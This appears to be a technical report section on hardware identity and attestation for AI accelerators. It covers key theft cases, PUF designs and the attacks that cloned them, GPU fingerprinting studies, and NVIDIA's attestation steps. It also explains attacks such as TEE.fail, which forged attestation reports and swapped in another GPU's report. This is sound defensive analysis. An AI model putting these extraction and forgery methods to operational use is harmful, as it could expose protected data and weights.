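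Data on the real chip stay safe only because designs like GuardNN and the H100 use fresh keys for each session. If a chip instead derives its encryption keys from a fused secret, as SGX does for stored data, a thief with that secret may be able to decrypt old data as well.

A false certificate has almost the same effect as a copied key, but it is easier to fix because the vendor can revoke it without affecting any real chip. If an attacker copies a key, the real chip and the impostor have the same key and certificate, so revoking that certificate stops both.

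### SecurID, SIM cards and AMD's secure processor

Three well-known cases show stored secrets leaking at different points: from the maker's own systems, on the way to customers, and from finished chips.

In March 2011, the security company RSA announced that intruders had taken information about SecurID, its system of login tokens. Each token computes a new six-digit code every minute from a secret seed, and the customer's server checks the code using a copy of the seed. In June, RSA confirmed that attackers had used the stolen information in an attack on the defence company Lockheed Martin, and offered to replace tokens, of which about 40 million were in use. RSA's parent company, EMC, booked a $66 million charge for the response.

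A SecurID server needs copies of the token seeds to compute the same codes, but verifying an accelerator's identity doesn't require a copy of its private key, since anyone can check a signature with the public key. An accelerator vendor that stores private keys or root secrets takes on a risk that generating them on the die would avoid. If those secrets leaked, replacing the affected accelerators would also cost far more than replacing tokens.

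In February 2015, The Intercept reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the British and American intelligence agencies GCHQ and NSA had broken into the networks of Gemalto, the largest maker of SIM cards, to steal keys. The agencies also looked for key files being sent from card makers to phone companies. Gemalto conceded a few days later that the two agencies had probably attacked it in 2010 and 2011. It said the intruders had reached only its office networks and could not have stolen keys on a massive scale, because it had already introduced secure transfers for most customers. It also said stolen keys would have exposed calls only on second-generation networks.

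Gemalto had the most to lose, and it based its account on an investigation that took less than a week and looked at events four or five years earlier. For accelerators, the reported method matters more than the number of keys, because an attacker who cannot get into the HSM can instead intercept the secrets on their way to the factory.

As in the example above, a copied GPU identity key does not decrypt recorded sessions. But a stolen SIM secret lets a thief decrypt recorded calls from a second-generation phone, because the phone derives its encryption key from that secret and a random number that the network sends unencrypted.

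*One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren, Jacob and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on the secure processor in three generations of AMD's finished server chips. The researchers briefly disturbed the processor's supply voltage, which made it skip a check and run their own code. This gave them the keys behind AMD's attestation reports. AMD's newest scheme at the time derived a different key for each firmware version, so that users could reject chips with old firmware. The researchers extracted the secrets from which the chip derives these keys and could then compute valid keys for any version.

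The attack needed physical access to one processor, but the attacker could then use the stolen key to forge reports for a server anywhere. Generating the key on the die would not have prevented this, because the chip must be able to use its secret wherever the secret came from. For accelerators, the case shows that a key extracted from one chip can be enough to deceive any user who trusts all genuine chips equally.

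The researchers could also load altered firmware into a running server and decrypt virtual machines' memory. This attack required control of the chip protecting the data, and a copy of the identity key alone would not have been enough.

### Revoking a fused key

Software that verifies an NVIDIA GPU uses an NVIDIA service to check whether each certificate in the chain is still valid. NVIDIA can therefore revoke one chip's certificate after learning that someone has copied the chip's key. But it may not find out until the thief uses the key carelessly or sells it.

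If someone steals a provisioner authority's signing key, the vendor can set up a new authority and issue new certificates for the same chips without changing them, as long as it has a reliable list of their public keys. If someone steals the fused secrets of 100,000 chips, new certificates don't help, because the thief has the matching private keys. The vendor must then either bar those working chips from confidential computing or leave users unable to tell them from impostors.

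Firmware updates don't help either if the thief has the root secrets, as the AMD case shows. Intel's customers now face this problem in practice. The TEE.fail attack of 2025 made it possible to extract a server's certification key. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a post on Intel's forum, Elod asked, among other things, what an owner can do after such a theft and how long Intel's system takes to reject the stolen key.

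OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* describes a more flexible arrangement, in which a chip can sign its own identity certificate and users check that certificate against a registry of genuine devices. The registry's operator can remove or replace individual identities after the chips are deployed. Users have to trust that operator as they would a certificate authority.

Owners can also issue their own certificates. A draft Open Compute Project specification, with contributors from AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Broadcom, describes an operator that checks a new device against the vendor's certificate once, then issues its own certificate for the device. A later theft of the vendor's root key would not affect the operator's checks on devices it had already certified. Certifying an identity that includes field entropy also protects the operator against an earlier leak of the factory secret.

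The draft also tries to prevent false enrolment. With the existing standard command, a device signs a certificate request only with the new key, which doesn't show which device the request came from. The draft adds a second signature, made with a key already certified for that device, over a fresh random number from the requester. This helps only if nobody has copied the earlier key.

A customer who distrusts the operator gains nothing from the operator's certificates. The draft allows tenants to issue their own, but a tenant must still be able to trust its first contact with the chip. Support for customer certificates also varies across NVIDIA's products. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Certificates* describes a network card that can store customers' certificate chains, while its *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* rules out certificates from anyone but NVIDIA for its external security controllers.

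### When the signature method ages

A fused key can remain in use after the cryptography it relies on is broken. Caliptra's factory identity certificate is valid until the year 9999. One of its two signature methods is ECDSA, which a large enough quantum computer could break. An attacker could then compute the private key from the public key in the certificate and copy identity keys without breaking into a factory or touching a chip.

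Caliptra 2.0 therefore adds ML-DSA-87, a second signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. Its signatures are 4,627 bytes long, compared with 96 for ECDSA. If users require both signatures, an attacker has to break both methods.

ML-DSA, the newer method, has had much less scrutiny than ECDSA. *A Theoretical Attack with a Practical Lesson for Chip Security* (Design & Reuse, December 2026), by two employees of the chip-security company Rambus, reports that an internal Anthropic model found a new quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-DSA. The attack needs far more computation than earlier ones and is completely impractical, but the writers expect AI to speed up the search for such weaknesses while chips stay in use for longer.

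A chip that stores a random secret can derive a key for a new signature method from it if the chip's permanent start-up code supports that method. If the fuses hold a private key for one method, the chip can't convert that key to work with another. Updated firmware could generate a new key and have the old one certify it, but this has to happen while the old method is still secure, because attackers who can forge the old signature can also certify keys of their own.

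## What physically unclonable functions change

A chip with a physically unclonable function (PUF) derives the same key at every start from tiny differences between its transistors, so it doesn't store the key in fuses, where a later owner might read it. The factory can't control these differences, so two chips made with the same masks get different keys.

### Defining properties

A PUF takes an input, called a challenge, and returns a response. Bellemare lists five properties it should have:

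- The chip can compute the response easily.
- The response contains information about which chip produced it.
- The same challenge gives the same response each time, apart from a small error.
- Nobody can build a device or write a program that gives the same responses.
- Physically altering the chip changes its responses.

Engineers can measure a PUF's error rate and the differences between chips, but showing that nobody can copy a PUF is much harder. The only systems with a proof of this depend on quantum physics.

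Cryptographers use a more exact definition, which Ostrovsky, Scafuro and colleagues, in *Universally Composable Secure Computation with (Malicious) Physically Uncloneable Functions*, adopt from earlier work. Any two responses to the same challenge must differ in fewer than a fixed number of bits. Responses must also be unpredictable:

H̃∞(PUF(q) | PUF(Q)) ≥ m

Here Q is a list of challenges whose responses the attacker already knows, and q is a new challenge that differs from each of them in at least a set number of bits. H̃∞ is the average min-entropy, which measures how hard a value is to guess. If it is m bits, the best guess is right with an average probability of at most 1 in 2ᵐ.

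### Why challenge–response PUFs keep failing

PUFs with a huge number of possible challenges are called "strong", and those with only a few are called "weak". The names don't describe how secure the PUFs are. A verifier can use a strong PUF to recognise a chip without any key. While it still has the chip, the verifier records the chip's responses to many random challenges. Later, it sends one of those challenges again and compares the new response with the recorded one.

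The best-known strong PUF is the arbiter PUF, in which two signals race through a series of stages. At each stage, one bit of the challenge determines whether the signals stay on their paths or swap. The response is 1 or 0, depending on which signal arrives first. With 64 stages, there are 2⁶⁴ challenges, far too many to record. But delays simply add up, so the response r follows a short formula:

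r = 1 if w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w₆₅φ₆₅ > 0, and otherwise r = 0

Each φ is +1 or −1, and anyone can compute it from the challenge. The 65 numbers w describe the delays in this particular chip. An attacker who has seen enough challenges and responses can estimate w and predict all the other responses.

*Physically Unclonable Functions and AI* (Ganji and Tajik, 2020) reviews almost two decades of such attacks. Soon after the first designs appeared, researchers showed that a perceptron, one of the simplest machine-learning methods, could learn an arbiter PUF. Designers then combined several arbiter PUFs with XOR, but researchers modeled those with logistic regression. Several later designs meant to resist machine learning also failed. One attack worked on a PUF in a real radio-frequency tag by sending the same challenges repeatedly and using the changes in some responses, which occur when the race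 is close.

Weak PUFs mostly avoid this problem because the chip uses their responses internally to make a key and never sends them out. An attacker on the network therefore has no examples to learn from. An accelerator that derived its identity key from a PUF would use this type.

### From an SRAM power-up pattern to a key

The most common weak PUF uses SRAM, the type of memory found in on-chip caches. Each SRAM cell contains two inverters in a loop, and one is usually slightly stronger, so the cell tends to settle on the same value each time it receives power. A few hundred bytes of SRAM therefore contain a pattern specific to the chip until something overwrites it.

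The pattern is not quite the same each time, because temperature, voltage and ageing affect the cells. A key with even one wrong bit is useless, so the chip has to correct the errors:

1. At enrolment, usually in the factory, the chip reads the power-up pattern and generates a random key.
2. It repeats each key bit several times, XORs the repeated bits with the pattern, and stores the result as helper data.
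3. At each later start, it reads the pattern again and XORs it with the helper data. This gives back the repeated key bits, with an error wherever a cell has changed.
4. It takes the majority value in each group, hashes the corrected bits into a root secret, and derives its identity key from that.

For example, suppose the chip uses five cells for a key bit of 1, and they start as 01101. XORing this pattern with the repeated key bit, 11111, gives the helper data, 10010. At a later start, the third cell is 0 instead of 1, so the pattern is 01001. XORing this with the helper data gives 11011, and the majority is still 1.

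How often this fails depends on the error rate. If each cell has a 10% chance of being wrong and the chip uses 15 cells per bit, the majority is wrong when at least eight cells are:

P = Σ C(15, k) · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9¹⁵⁻ᵏ for k = 8 to 15, or about 3.4 × 10⁻⁵

C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k cells out of 15. A 256-bit key is correct only if all 256 majority votes are correct, so the key is wrong in 1 − (1 − P)²⁵⁶ of starts, or about 0.9%. An operator restarting 100,000 such accelerators would find about 860 with the wrong key. Using more cells per bit helps, but a two-stage code is far more efficient. In the last row of the table, majority voting over five cells cuts the error rate from 10% to 0.86%, and a standard error-correcting code then repairs up to 18 wrong bits in each block of 255.

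| Error correction | SRAM cells needed | Starts that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of 15 cells per bit | 3,840 | 0.9% |
| Majority of 33 cells per bit | 8,448 | about 6 in 10 million |
| Majority of 5, then a code for two blocks of 255 bits | 2,550 | fewer than 1 in 100 billion |

The helper data can be public, because they don't reveal the key if every cell is equally likely to start as 0 or 1. In the example, an attacker who sees 10010 knows that the cells started as either 01101, for a key bit of 1, or 10010, for a key bit of 0, and that both are equally likely. But if cells start as 1 60% of the time, the pattern with more ones is the better guess. With 15 cells per bit, that guess is right 79% of the time, and the chance of guessing all 256 bits on the first attempt rises from 1 in 2²⁵⁶ to about 1 in 2⁸⁸. Designers can make up for this by collecting more bits than they need and hashing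 them down to the length of the key.

The correction circuit can leak too. Ganji and Tajik cite an attack that recovered PUF responses from the power consumption of this step.

### What Sanctum assumes about its maker

The advantage of a PUF over fuses is that a switched-off chip contains no key to read. The helper data remain in storage, but they are of little use without the PUF's pattern. A PUF-derived key never needs to leave the chip, but neither does a key that the chip generates at random and burns into its own fuses.

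Sisinni, Ferro and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Rooted Device Identity for IoT*, built this into a small RISC-V processor. Their PUF compares the speeds of ring oscillators, loops of inverters that switch back and forth at slightly different rates. At each start the chip regenerates its root secret and combines it with a hash of the first piece of replaceable firmware:

device secret = HMAC(root secret, hash of the firmware)

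HMAC hashes data together with a key. Any change to this firmware changes the result, so altered firmware can't obtain the original's keys. The additions lengthened start-up by less than 1%.

Sanctum, the research processor designed for an "honest-but-curious" manufacturer, also uses a PUF for secure start-up and attestation. The PUF helps against a manufacturer that builds the chip as designed but tries to read the secret, because no key is stored in a database or included in the data sent to the factory's tester. The design must still prevent the tester from reading the PUF's response through the chip's test modes.

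Sanctum's assumption suits a foundry that follows its customer's layout but has careless or nosy staff, not one that changes the layout. A PUF protects the attestation key only while the chip is off. Bellemare also points out that neither Sanctum nor Intel's SGX protects the key from power analysis while the chip is using it.

### The public key still needs a certificate

A remote user can't tell whether a public key came from a PUF, from fuses or from a program on a laptop, so someone still has to certify it. In Sisinni and colleagues' design, the certificates lead back to the manufacturer.

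With a physically unclonable function, the vendor can no longer copy the chip's key but can still certify a false one. False enrolment also remains possible, as it does for any key generated on the die.

### Malicious PUFs

A foundry can replace the PUF with an ordinary circuit that imitates one. Rührmair and van Dijk describe a simple version in *PUFs in Security Protocols*. The circuit computes its responses with a pseudorandom function, which turns a short secret seed into random-looking output. Whoever built the circuit knows the seed and can compute every response without having the chip. Nobody else can tell these responses from real ones by sending challenges and looking at the answers.

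The foundry could compute an accelerator's fake power-up pattern from the chip's serial number and a secret seed, much as it could rig the random number generator, and flip a few bits at random to imitate noise. It could then work out every chip's key without any leak.

Rührmair and van Dijk also describe malicious additions to a genuine PUF:

- A challenge-logging PUF records every challenge it receives and releases the list when it receives a secret one.
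- A communicating PUF sends challenges or responses to its maker by radio.
- A "marionette" PUF asks its maker by radio what to answer each time.

For a key-generating PUF, the simplest such addition would be a trojan that copies the finished key. The PUF itself would be genuine and would pass any test of its randomness.

Ostrovsky and colleagues formalized the idea in a model where the attacker can supply any device that accepts challenges and returns responses in the right format, even one that stores data or runs hidden code. They proved that two parties can still use such devices to carry out any joint computation securely, but only with additional mathematical assumptions and only if a malicious PUF can't contact its maker after delivery.

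In *Universally Composable Commitments with Communicating Malicious Physically Uncloneable Functions*, Abecasis, Mateus and Vlachou (2025) relaxed the ban on contact between a malicious PUF and its maker. Their protocol lets one party commit to a value and reveal it later without being able to change it. They could prove it secure only if malicious PUFs have no memory of earlier challenges and can receive messages from their maker but not send any. An accelerator has memory and a network connection, so neither restriction would hold for a malicious PUF inside one.

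These proofs concern parties who hand each other PUFs, and Rührmair and van Dijk consider simple key storage less affected than such protocols. That is reasonable if the attacker is a later owner of the chip, but a malicious foundry can compute the responses and so break key storage too.

Certifying that a PUF is unaltered is difficult. A trusted authority could publish some known responses, but checking against them would not reveal an added logger, because the logger leaves the responses unchanged. Opening the chip to look for additions destroys it. Rührmair and van Dijk add that an efficient way to check that a PUF is unaltered could also protect chips with ordinary stored keys, which would make the PUF unnecessary.

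Even a genuine PUF may be easier for its maker to copy than for anyone else. *Clones of the Unclonable* (2022) describes how manufacturers could make many identical optical PUFs, which scatter light in a complex pattern, while outsiders still could not copy them. The method does not carry over directly to transistors, but it contradicts the usual assumption that a PUF is equally hard for everyone to clone.

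### PUFs that depend on the whole circuit

An SRAM PUF depends on a few thousand cells, so its output would stay the same if the foundry altered the crypto engine next to it. Bellemare noted that the key would have to depend on the entire circuit to show that the rest of the chip is unaltered.

Coating PUFs offer partial protection against physical attacks. They cover the chip with a layer containing random particles, and sensors on the chip measure the layer's electrical properties. *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions*, by Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues, considers sensor-based designs of this kind a possible answer to physical attacks, because an attacker who drills through the layer changes the response and loses the key.

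A PUF can only reveal changes made after enrolment. Its response is random, so nobody knows in advance what an unaltered chip should return. If the foundry adds a trojan before the chip is finished, the trojan is part of the circuit that produces the first response. The vendor enrols that response as genuine, and the chip keeps returning it. A PUF could be used to verify the original circuit only if someone inspected the same chip at enrolment without destroying it.

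Covering the whole circuit would also make the key harder to regenerate. An accelerator's compute die has billions of transistors that heat up and age at different rates depending on the workload. The error correction would have to remove these ordinary changes without also removing the change caused by a trojan, which may be smaller than the noise. As of December 2026, a PUF that covers a whole accelerator remains a research goal.

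### Attacks that read or cloned PUFs

Researchers have read SRAM PUFs with the equipment that chip companies use to find defects. *Feasibly clonable functions* (2013) reports that such equipment can recover the full response, and concludes that SRAM PUFs only "marginally improve security" over ordinary key storage. Helfmeier and colleagues show an image, taken with a 1,300-nanometre laser, of the values in the SRAM cells of a microcontroller made in a 180-nanometre process.

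The same team also made a physical copy. Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013) used a focused ion beam, a tool that cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale, to edit a second chip's circuit until its SRAM gave the same response as the original. An attacker would not need a physical copy to impersonate an accelerator, because a program given the response and the helper data can compute the key.

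SRAM detects tampering poorly, so it did not provide the tamper evidence that should have prevented these attacks. Helfmeier and colleagues report that attackers can remove up to 99% of a chip's thickness from the back without changing the response. They see a conflict because manufacturers want a PUF that works reliably in heat and cold, while tamper detection requires one that fails when someone interferes with it.

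Other attacks used different weaknesses:

- SRAM keeps its contents for a short time after the power goes off. *On the Effectiveness of the Remanence Decay Side-Channel to Clone Memory-based PUFs* (2013) used this to recover the secret pattern from chips that also use the PUF's cells as ordinary memory. After a brief power cut, some cells fall back to their power-up values while others keep what the attacker wrote, and the resulting changes in the chip's output reveal the pattern.
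- Some newer PUFs apply a high voltage to pairs of identical transistors until one in each pair breaks down. This makes the response very stable but leaves permanent damage. Bellemare cites researchers who located the damaged transistors with an electron microscope and reconstructed the key with very high accuracy.

All the attacks that use imaging or an ion beam require physical possession of the chip and a well-equipped laboratory. Most of the published demonstrations also used chips made with old manufacturing processes. An SRAM cell in a 2-nanometre process is much smaller than the wavelength of the laser in the microcontroller example, so neighbouring cells would probably blur together in the image. The same attack is therefore unlikely to work on a new accelerator, though this does not rule out other methods.

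An attacker may also ignore the PUF. Helfmeier and colleagues note that probes can read data from a chip's internal wiring after the crypto engine has decrypted it. How the chip made the key doesn't matter in that case.

### Fingerprinting GPUs already in use

GPUs also differ from one another in ways that ordinary software can measure, even if their makers never added a PUF. *CPU-Auth* (2026), a study of CPU fingerprints, gives two requirements for a good fingerprint. It must be unique, meaning that two devices rarely share one, and stable, meaning that neither time nor deliberate interference changes it.

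In *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) made such a fingerprint from delays inside the GPU. An NVIDIA GPU contains many streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the blocks that carry out the calculations. Each SM reads from a shared level-2 cache spread across the die, and the read time depends partly on distance. On one L40, a data-centre card with 142 active SMs, reads took between 222 and 339 clock cycles. Repeated measurements gave nearly the same times.

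They then measured a second L40. The two cards had almost the same average delay, 277.5 and 277.8 cycles, but their maps of delay by SM correlated at only 0.63. A classifier distinguished the cards every time, even after the researchers removed the difference in averages. The map stayed the same during an hour at full load.

The sample was two L40s and one RTX 5090, a consumer card. The two L40s are enough to show that cards of the same model can differ, but too few to show how often two cards in a large fleet would look alike. Alpay and Başaran think the differences come from manufacturing variation and from which SMs NVIDIA has switched off. The L40's die has 144 SMs, and there are only 10,296 ways to choose the two that are off. In a fleet of 100,000 L40s, many cards would have the same two SMs switched off, so manufacturing variation would have to distinguish them.

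The card's load during measurement also affects accuracy. A model trained to recognise individual SMs on an idle L40 was right only 8.5% of the time on the same card under load. Training it on measurements taken under load raised its accuracy to 91.4%.

In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) turned these maps into a small file that a cloud customer can check later. The file contains hashes of the measurement program, its settings and a statistical summary of the delays. They tested it on five rented GPUs: a V100, an H200 and three Blackwell models. The RTX 5090's map was almost unchanged after six hours at full load.

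The method also separated two Blackwell dies with 100% accuracy, but they came from different models, an RTX 5090 with 170 SMs and an RTX PRO 6000 with 188, so the result does not show that it can separate two cards of the same model. A customer can use the method to check whether they have received the right type of GPU. The B200, for instance, has two joined compute dies, and reads from one to the other took about 30 cycles longer.

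Other fingerprints identify only the GPU model. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses small rounding differences in calculations, which are the same for all GPUs of one model.

### Enrolling chips before sale

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes recording the fingerprint of every AI chip before it is sold. A trusted server would later have the chip repeat the measurement and use the response time to estimate how far away the chip is. The fingerprint is meant as an alternative to identity keys, which someone with physical access might extract.

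The fingerprinting program makes the GPU's streaming multiprocessors race to read and increase a shared counter. The order in which they succeed differs from chip to chip. A random number called a seed determines which threads take part and how long each one waits, so each seed gives a different fingerprint. The server keeps each seed secret until it is used and never uses one twice, so a chip's owner can't pass the check by sending back an old fingerprint.

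Tee and Happel tested 24 H200 GPUs with two seeds and ten runs per seed on each GPU, for a total of 480 runs. They used eight of every ten runs for enrolment and compared the other two with the whole set. Using a single run, they identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Using the better match from two runs, they identified it every time, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

The sample of 24 GPUs is the largest in the three studies that tried to recognise individual GPUs, but it forms only 276 pairs. If one pair in a thousand were too similar to tell apart, the test would probably have included no such pair, yet each GPU in a fleet of 100,000 would have about 100 lookalikes. Tee and Happel say they still need to test more GPUs and check whether fingerprints survive transport, power cycles, ageing and temperature changes.

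### Why a fingerprint is not a secret key

An identity key is useful because only the chip can use it. Any program running on an L40 can measure the chip's delay map without special privileges, so the operator and every earlier customer could have a copy. If the chip derived a signing key from that map, they could all derive the same key.

Someone who controls the connection can therefore easily imitate a fixed fingerprint. The operator measures the real GPU once and sends the saved map whenever a customer asks. The hashes in Alpay and Alpay's certificates show that nobody changed the summary after the program made it. They do not prove that the numbers came from the GPU, because the operator controls the machine and could feed the program false measurements.

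Seeds make imitation harder, because the attacker has to predict the GPU's answer to a new seed. Attackers solved the same problem for arbiter PUFs. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so an owner could collect nearly 30,000 examples a day from one GPU and train a model on them. A race between more than a hundred SMs is more complicated than a sum of 65 delays, and nobody has published a successful imitation. But Tee and Happel have not tested their method against an attacker, and they say that establishing its security would take several rounds of adversarial testing. They suggest developing many fingerprinting programs and holding some back, so that an attacker who could imitate all the known ones would still risk facing a new one.

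The GPU's owner could falsify a location estimate without imitating the GPU, by running the program faster. A 1% speedup would save 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal in optical fibre to travel about 2,900 kilometres and back, so the owner could move the GPU that far away without a visible delay.

Fingerprints could still make a stolen identity key less useful, because a thief on another continent would also have to produce the right fingerprint in time. The check is weaker against a dishonest data-centre operator, who can use the real GPU to pass the fingerprint test while a program with the stolen key receives the weights. Preventing this would require tying the fingerprint to the session key with a computation that only the GPU could do, which again requires a secret inside the chip.

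## What remote attestation proves

Unlike a fingerprint, NVIDIA's remote attestation relies on a secret fused into the chip. The customer checks the resulting evidence before releasing the weights.

### One attestation of an NVIDIA GPU

The program that checks the evidence, called the verifier, can run inside the customer's confidential virtual machine. Gu and colleagues followed the exchange on an H100 by intercepting calls in NVIDIA's driver and verification software. Together with NVIDIA's list of checks in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, their account gives these steps:

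1. The verifier picks a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. Unlike the nonce inside an ECDSA signature, this one is not secret.
2. The verifier collects five certificates. The GPU supplies the ones for its attestation key and its identity key. The driver supplies those of the provisioner, the GPU model and NVIDIA's root. The verifier replaces this root certificate with its own copy, because an attacker who controlled the driver could otherwise supply a complete false chain.
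3. The verifier checks the signatures up to the root and asks NVIDIA's revocation service about each certificate. These queries contain nonces too, so nobody can answer with an old "good".
4. The GPU signs a report with its attestation key. The report contains the verifier's nonce, 64 measurement records, and a block of data naming the driver and firmware versions.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the firmware identifier in the attestation certificate with the report.
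6. The verifier downloads two signed files of reference values from NVIDIA, one for the driver version and one for the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU's board. It checks the certificates behind those files as well.
7. The verifier compares the records with the reference values. If everything matches, the customer can switch the GPU to its ready state.

Each measurement record consists of a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting, and the hash's format and size. A record mᵢ passes if it is in Rᵢ, the set of values that NVIDIA allows at position i.

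The attestation key depends partly on the firmware measurements, so altered firmware cannot sign with the original firmware's key. These checks do not depend on how the identity key got into the chip.

NVIDIA's attestation does not check the kernel driver itself, although it includes "driver" measurements. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reported that verification still passed after loading a modified kernel driver. According to the reply, the GPU signs measurements of its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it.

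The driver negotiates the session keys with the GPU, so a malicious driver could give them away. The customer has to check the driver through the main processor's attestation, which covers the software in the virtual machine. For the same reason, Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* recommends Secure Boot, which restricts the machine to drivers with an accepted signature.

### The steps that depend on NVIDIA alone

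NVIDIA certifies the GPU, decides which certificates to revoke, and publishes the reference values. It also offers a Remote Attestation Service that does the whole comparison and returns a signed verdict, as NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes. A customer can avoid trusting the remote verdict by running the verifier locally, but the local verifier still relies on NVIDIA's root and reference values.

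The customer therefore has little to check NVIDIA's statements against. The developer on the forum also asked how to reproduce the driver measurements without querying a GPU, and the reply offered no method. Much of the firmware is closed, so an outsider can confirm that a GPU runs what NVIDIA released but can't easily find out what that firmware does. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes the same double role for the company's networking products, where NVIDIA both endorses the devices and supplies the "golden" values.

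The customer controls two parts of the process. The customer's verifier picks the nonce, which prevents an attacker from passing off an old report as new. *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* (Sardar, 2026) warns that a nonce chosen by the attested device would not prevent this, because the device could prepare a report in advance. The customer also decides what to do with the result, such as whether to refuse a GPU with debugging enabled.

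### What a valid report establishes

If the cryptography is sound, a valid report shows that someone who could use a key certified under NVIDIA's root signed its measurements after the verifier chose the nonce. It also shows that the measurements match values NVIDIA has published and that NVIDIA's service did not list the certificates as revoked.

Most customers want to conclude more than this, namely that an unaltered die is running the stated firmware in the expected data centre and will receive their data. That takes seven further premises:

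1. NVIDIA's certificate authorities have certified only keys that belong to genuine GPUs.
2. Nobody outside the GPU can use its keys.
3. The die matches NVIDIA's design, including the circuits that measure the firmware.
4. The approved firmware has no flaw that exposes the data.
5. The GPU that signed the report is the one that will receive the data.
6. The confidential virtual machine is genuine, and so are the driver and verifier inside it.
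7. The machine is somewhere that nobody can tamper with it, or it can withstand the tampering.

The attestation report contains no evidence about the machine's location. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that discussions of TEEs routinely confuse hardware isolation, the measurement of software, and custody of the machine. A signature can be evidence of the first two, but custody needs a separate statement from someone who knows where the machine is. Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers behind two attacks described below, said in an interview reproduced in Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) that a user cannot tell whether a server is in a reputable facility or "an attacker's basement".

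A report also describes the GPU at one moment. If a session lasts for weeks, the customer needs fresh reports, or another reason to think nothing has changed since the first one.

### What attestation catches

Even with these gaps, attestation makes several frauds difficult. A counterfeit GPU without a certified key fails the certificate chain check, even if it looks and performs like the real product. A seller can't pass off an older GPU as an H100 to customers who check the certified model. A GPU with modified or outdated firmware produces measurements that differ from the reference values for the version the customer expects. The verifier's output also shows whether secure boot is on and whether debugging is enabled, so customers should be able to spot a GPU left in a test mode.

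Attestation can also detect some hardware changes. For certain Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA introduced a repair that permanently switches off faulty HBM channels by programming fuses. The repair changed the measurements, so GPUs that NVIDIA considered healthy failed attestation. NVIDIA told customers to upgrade to driver r550.127.05 or later, which accepts the repaired GPUs.

The repair showed up because it changed the fuses, which the GPU measures. A device added to the memory wires would not change the fuses, so the measurements would stay the same.

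Google Cloud lists another false alarm like this one as a known issue. Record 9 sometimes fails to match until the customer fully stops and restarts the virtual machine. Staff who often see such mismatches may start to treat them as routine and overlook one caused by an attacker.

### Keys taken from the main processor: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that challenged the assumption that a processor's keys stay inside it. All three used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a server's main processor and its memory modules.

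Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure* reports that a US team and a European team worked independently and published their attacks within days of each other. The American attack, WireTap, only read the memory traffic, while the European one, Battering RAM, tampered with it. Both attacks worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. Keysight (2025) puts the cost of the interposers at $50 to $1,000.

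The WireTap attack recovered the key that signs attestation reports for Intel's SGX. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the interposer used in the attack cost less than $1,000 in second-hand parts, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* says extracting the key took up to 45 minutes.

The weakness was in the encryption mode. Intel's server processors use AES-XTS, which, unlike counter mode, has no version numbers, so the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same ciphertext. An eavesdropper can't decrypt the memory directly, but can recognise when a known value reappears.

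Recognising values is enough to recover an ECDSA private key. To sign, the processor multiplies a point on a curve by a secret nonce k, and software often speeds this up with a table of precomputed results. If the software handles a 256-bit k four bits at a time, it makes 64 lookups in a table of 16 entries. Someone who can recognise which entry the processor used each time learns all of k, and can then compute the private key from a single signature.

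In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended the attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but they built theirs for less than $1,000 using second-hand parts and an outdated logic analyser, an instrument that records digital signals. They also had to modify the server's operating system to place the data they wanted on the memory module they were monitoring. Unlike a thief on the internet, a data-centre operator has both physical access to the server and control of its operating system.

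Researchers took the Intel Provisioning Certification Key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. This key certifies the keys that sign a machine's attestation reports, so the researchers could create their own signing keys and forge reports for SGX and for TDX, Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines. The forged reports came from software running without any protection.

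Protecting that one key would not be enough. On AMD's Zen 5 server processors, the researchers recovered signing keys from an ordinary cryptographic library inside a confidential virtual machine. They also tested Secret, a blockchain network that shares one master key among its machines. They took a key from the protected program and used it to obtain the master key, without attacking the attestation system.

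None of these attacks took a key from a GPU. The interposers sat on the connections between the main processor and removable memory modules, while an H100's memory is inside the package. The GPU's attestation failed anyway, because it depends on the main processor.

### A GPU report from another computer

According to Intel's documentation, a GPU on its own is not a complete TEE, and the confidential virtual machine on the main processor establishes trust in the GPU. The customer first checks a report from the main processor, which shows that the right software is running in the virtual machine. That software then checks the GPU, so the customer relies on the virtual machine to report correctly which GPU it is using.

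Chuang and colleagues replaced the virtual machine with an unprotected program and forged the main processor's report. They then presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. The certificates, the measurements and NVIDIA's signature were all genuine, but they came from a GPU that was not doing the work. They demonstrated this on two applications, including a front end for a language model, built with dstack, a toolkit from the blockchain company Phala. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without TEE protection.

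A nonce does not prevent this, because an attacker with access to a real GPU anywhere can pass it the customer's nonce and get back a fresh report. The substitution can be detected only if the GPU's report is tied to the processor and the connection that will carry the data.

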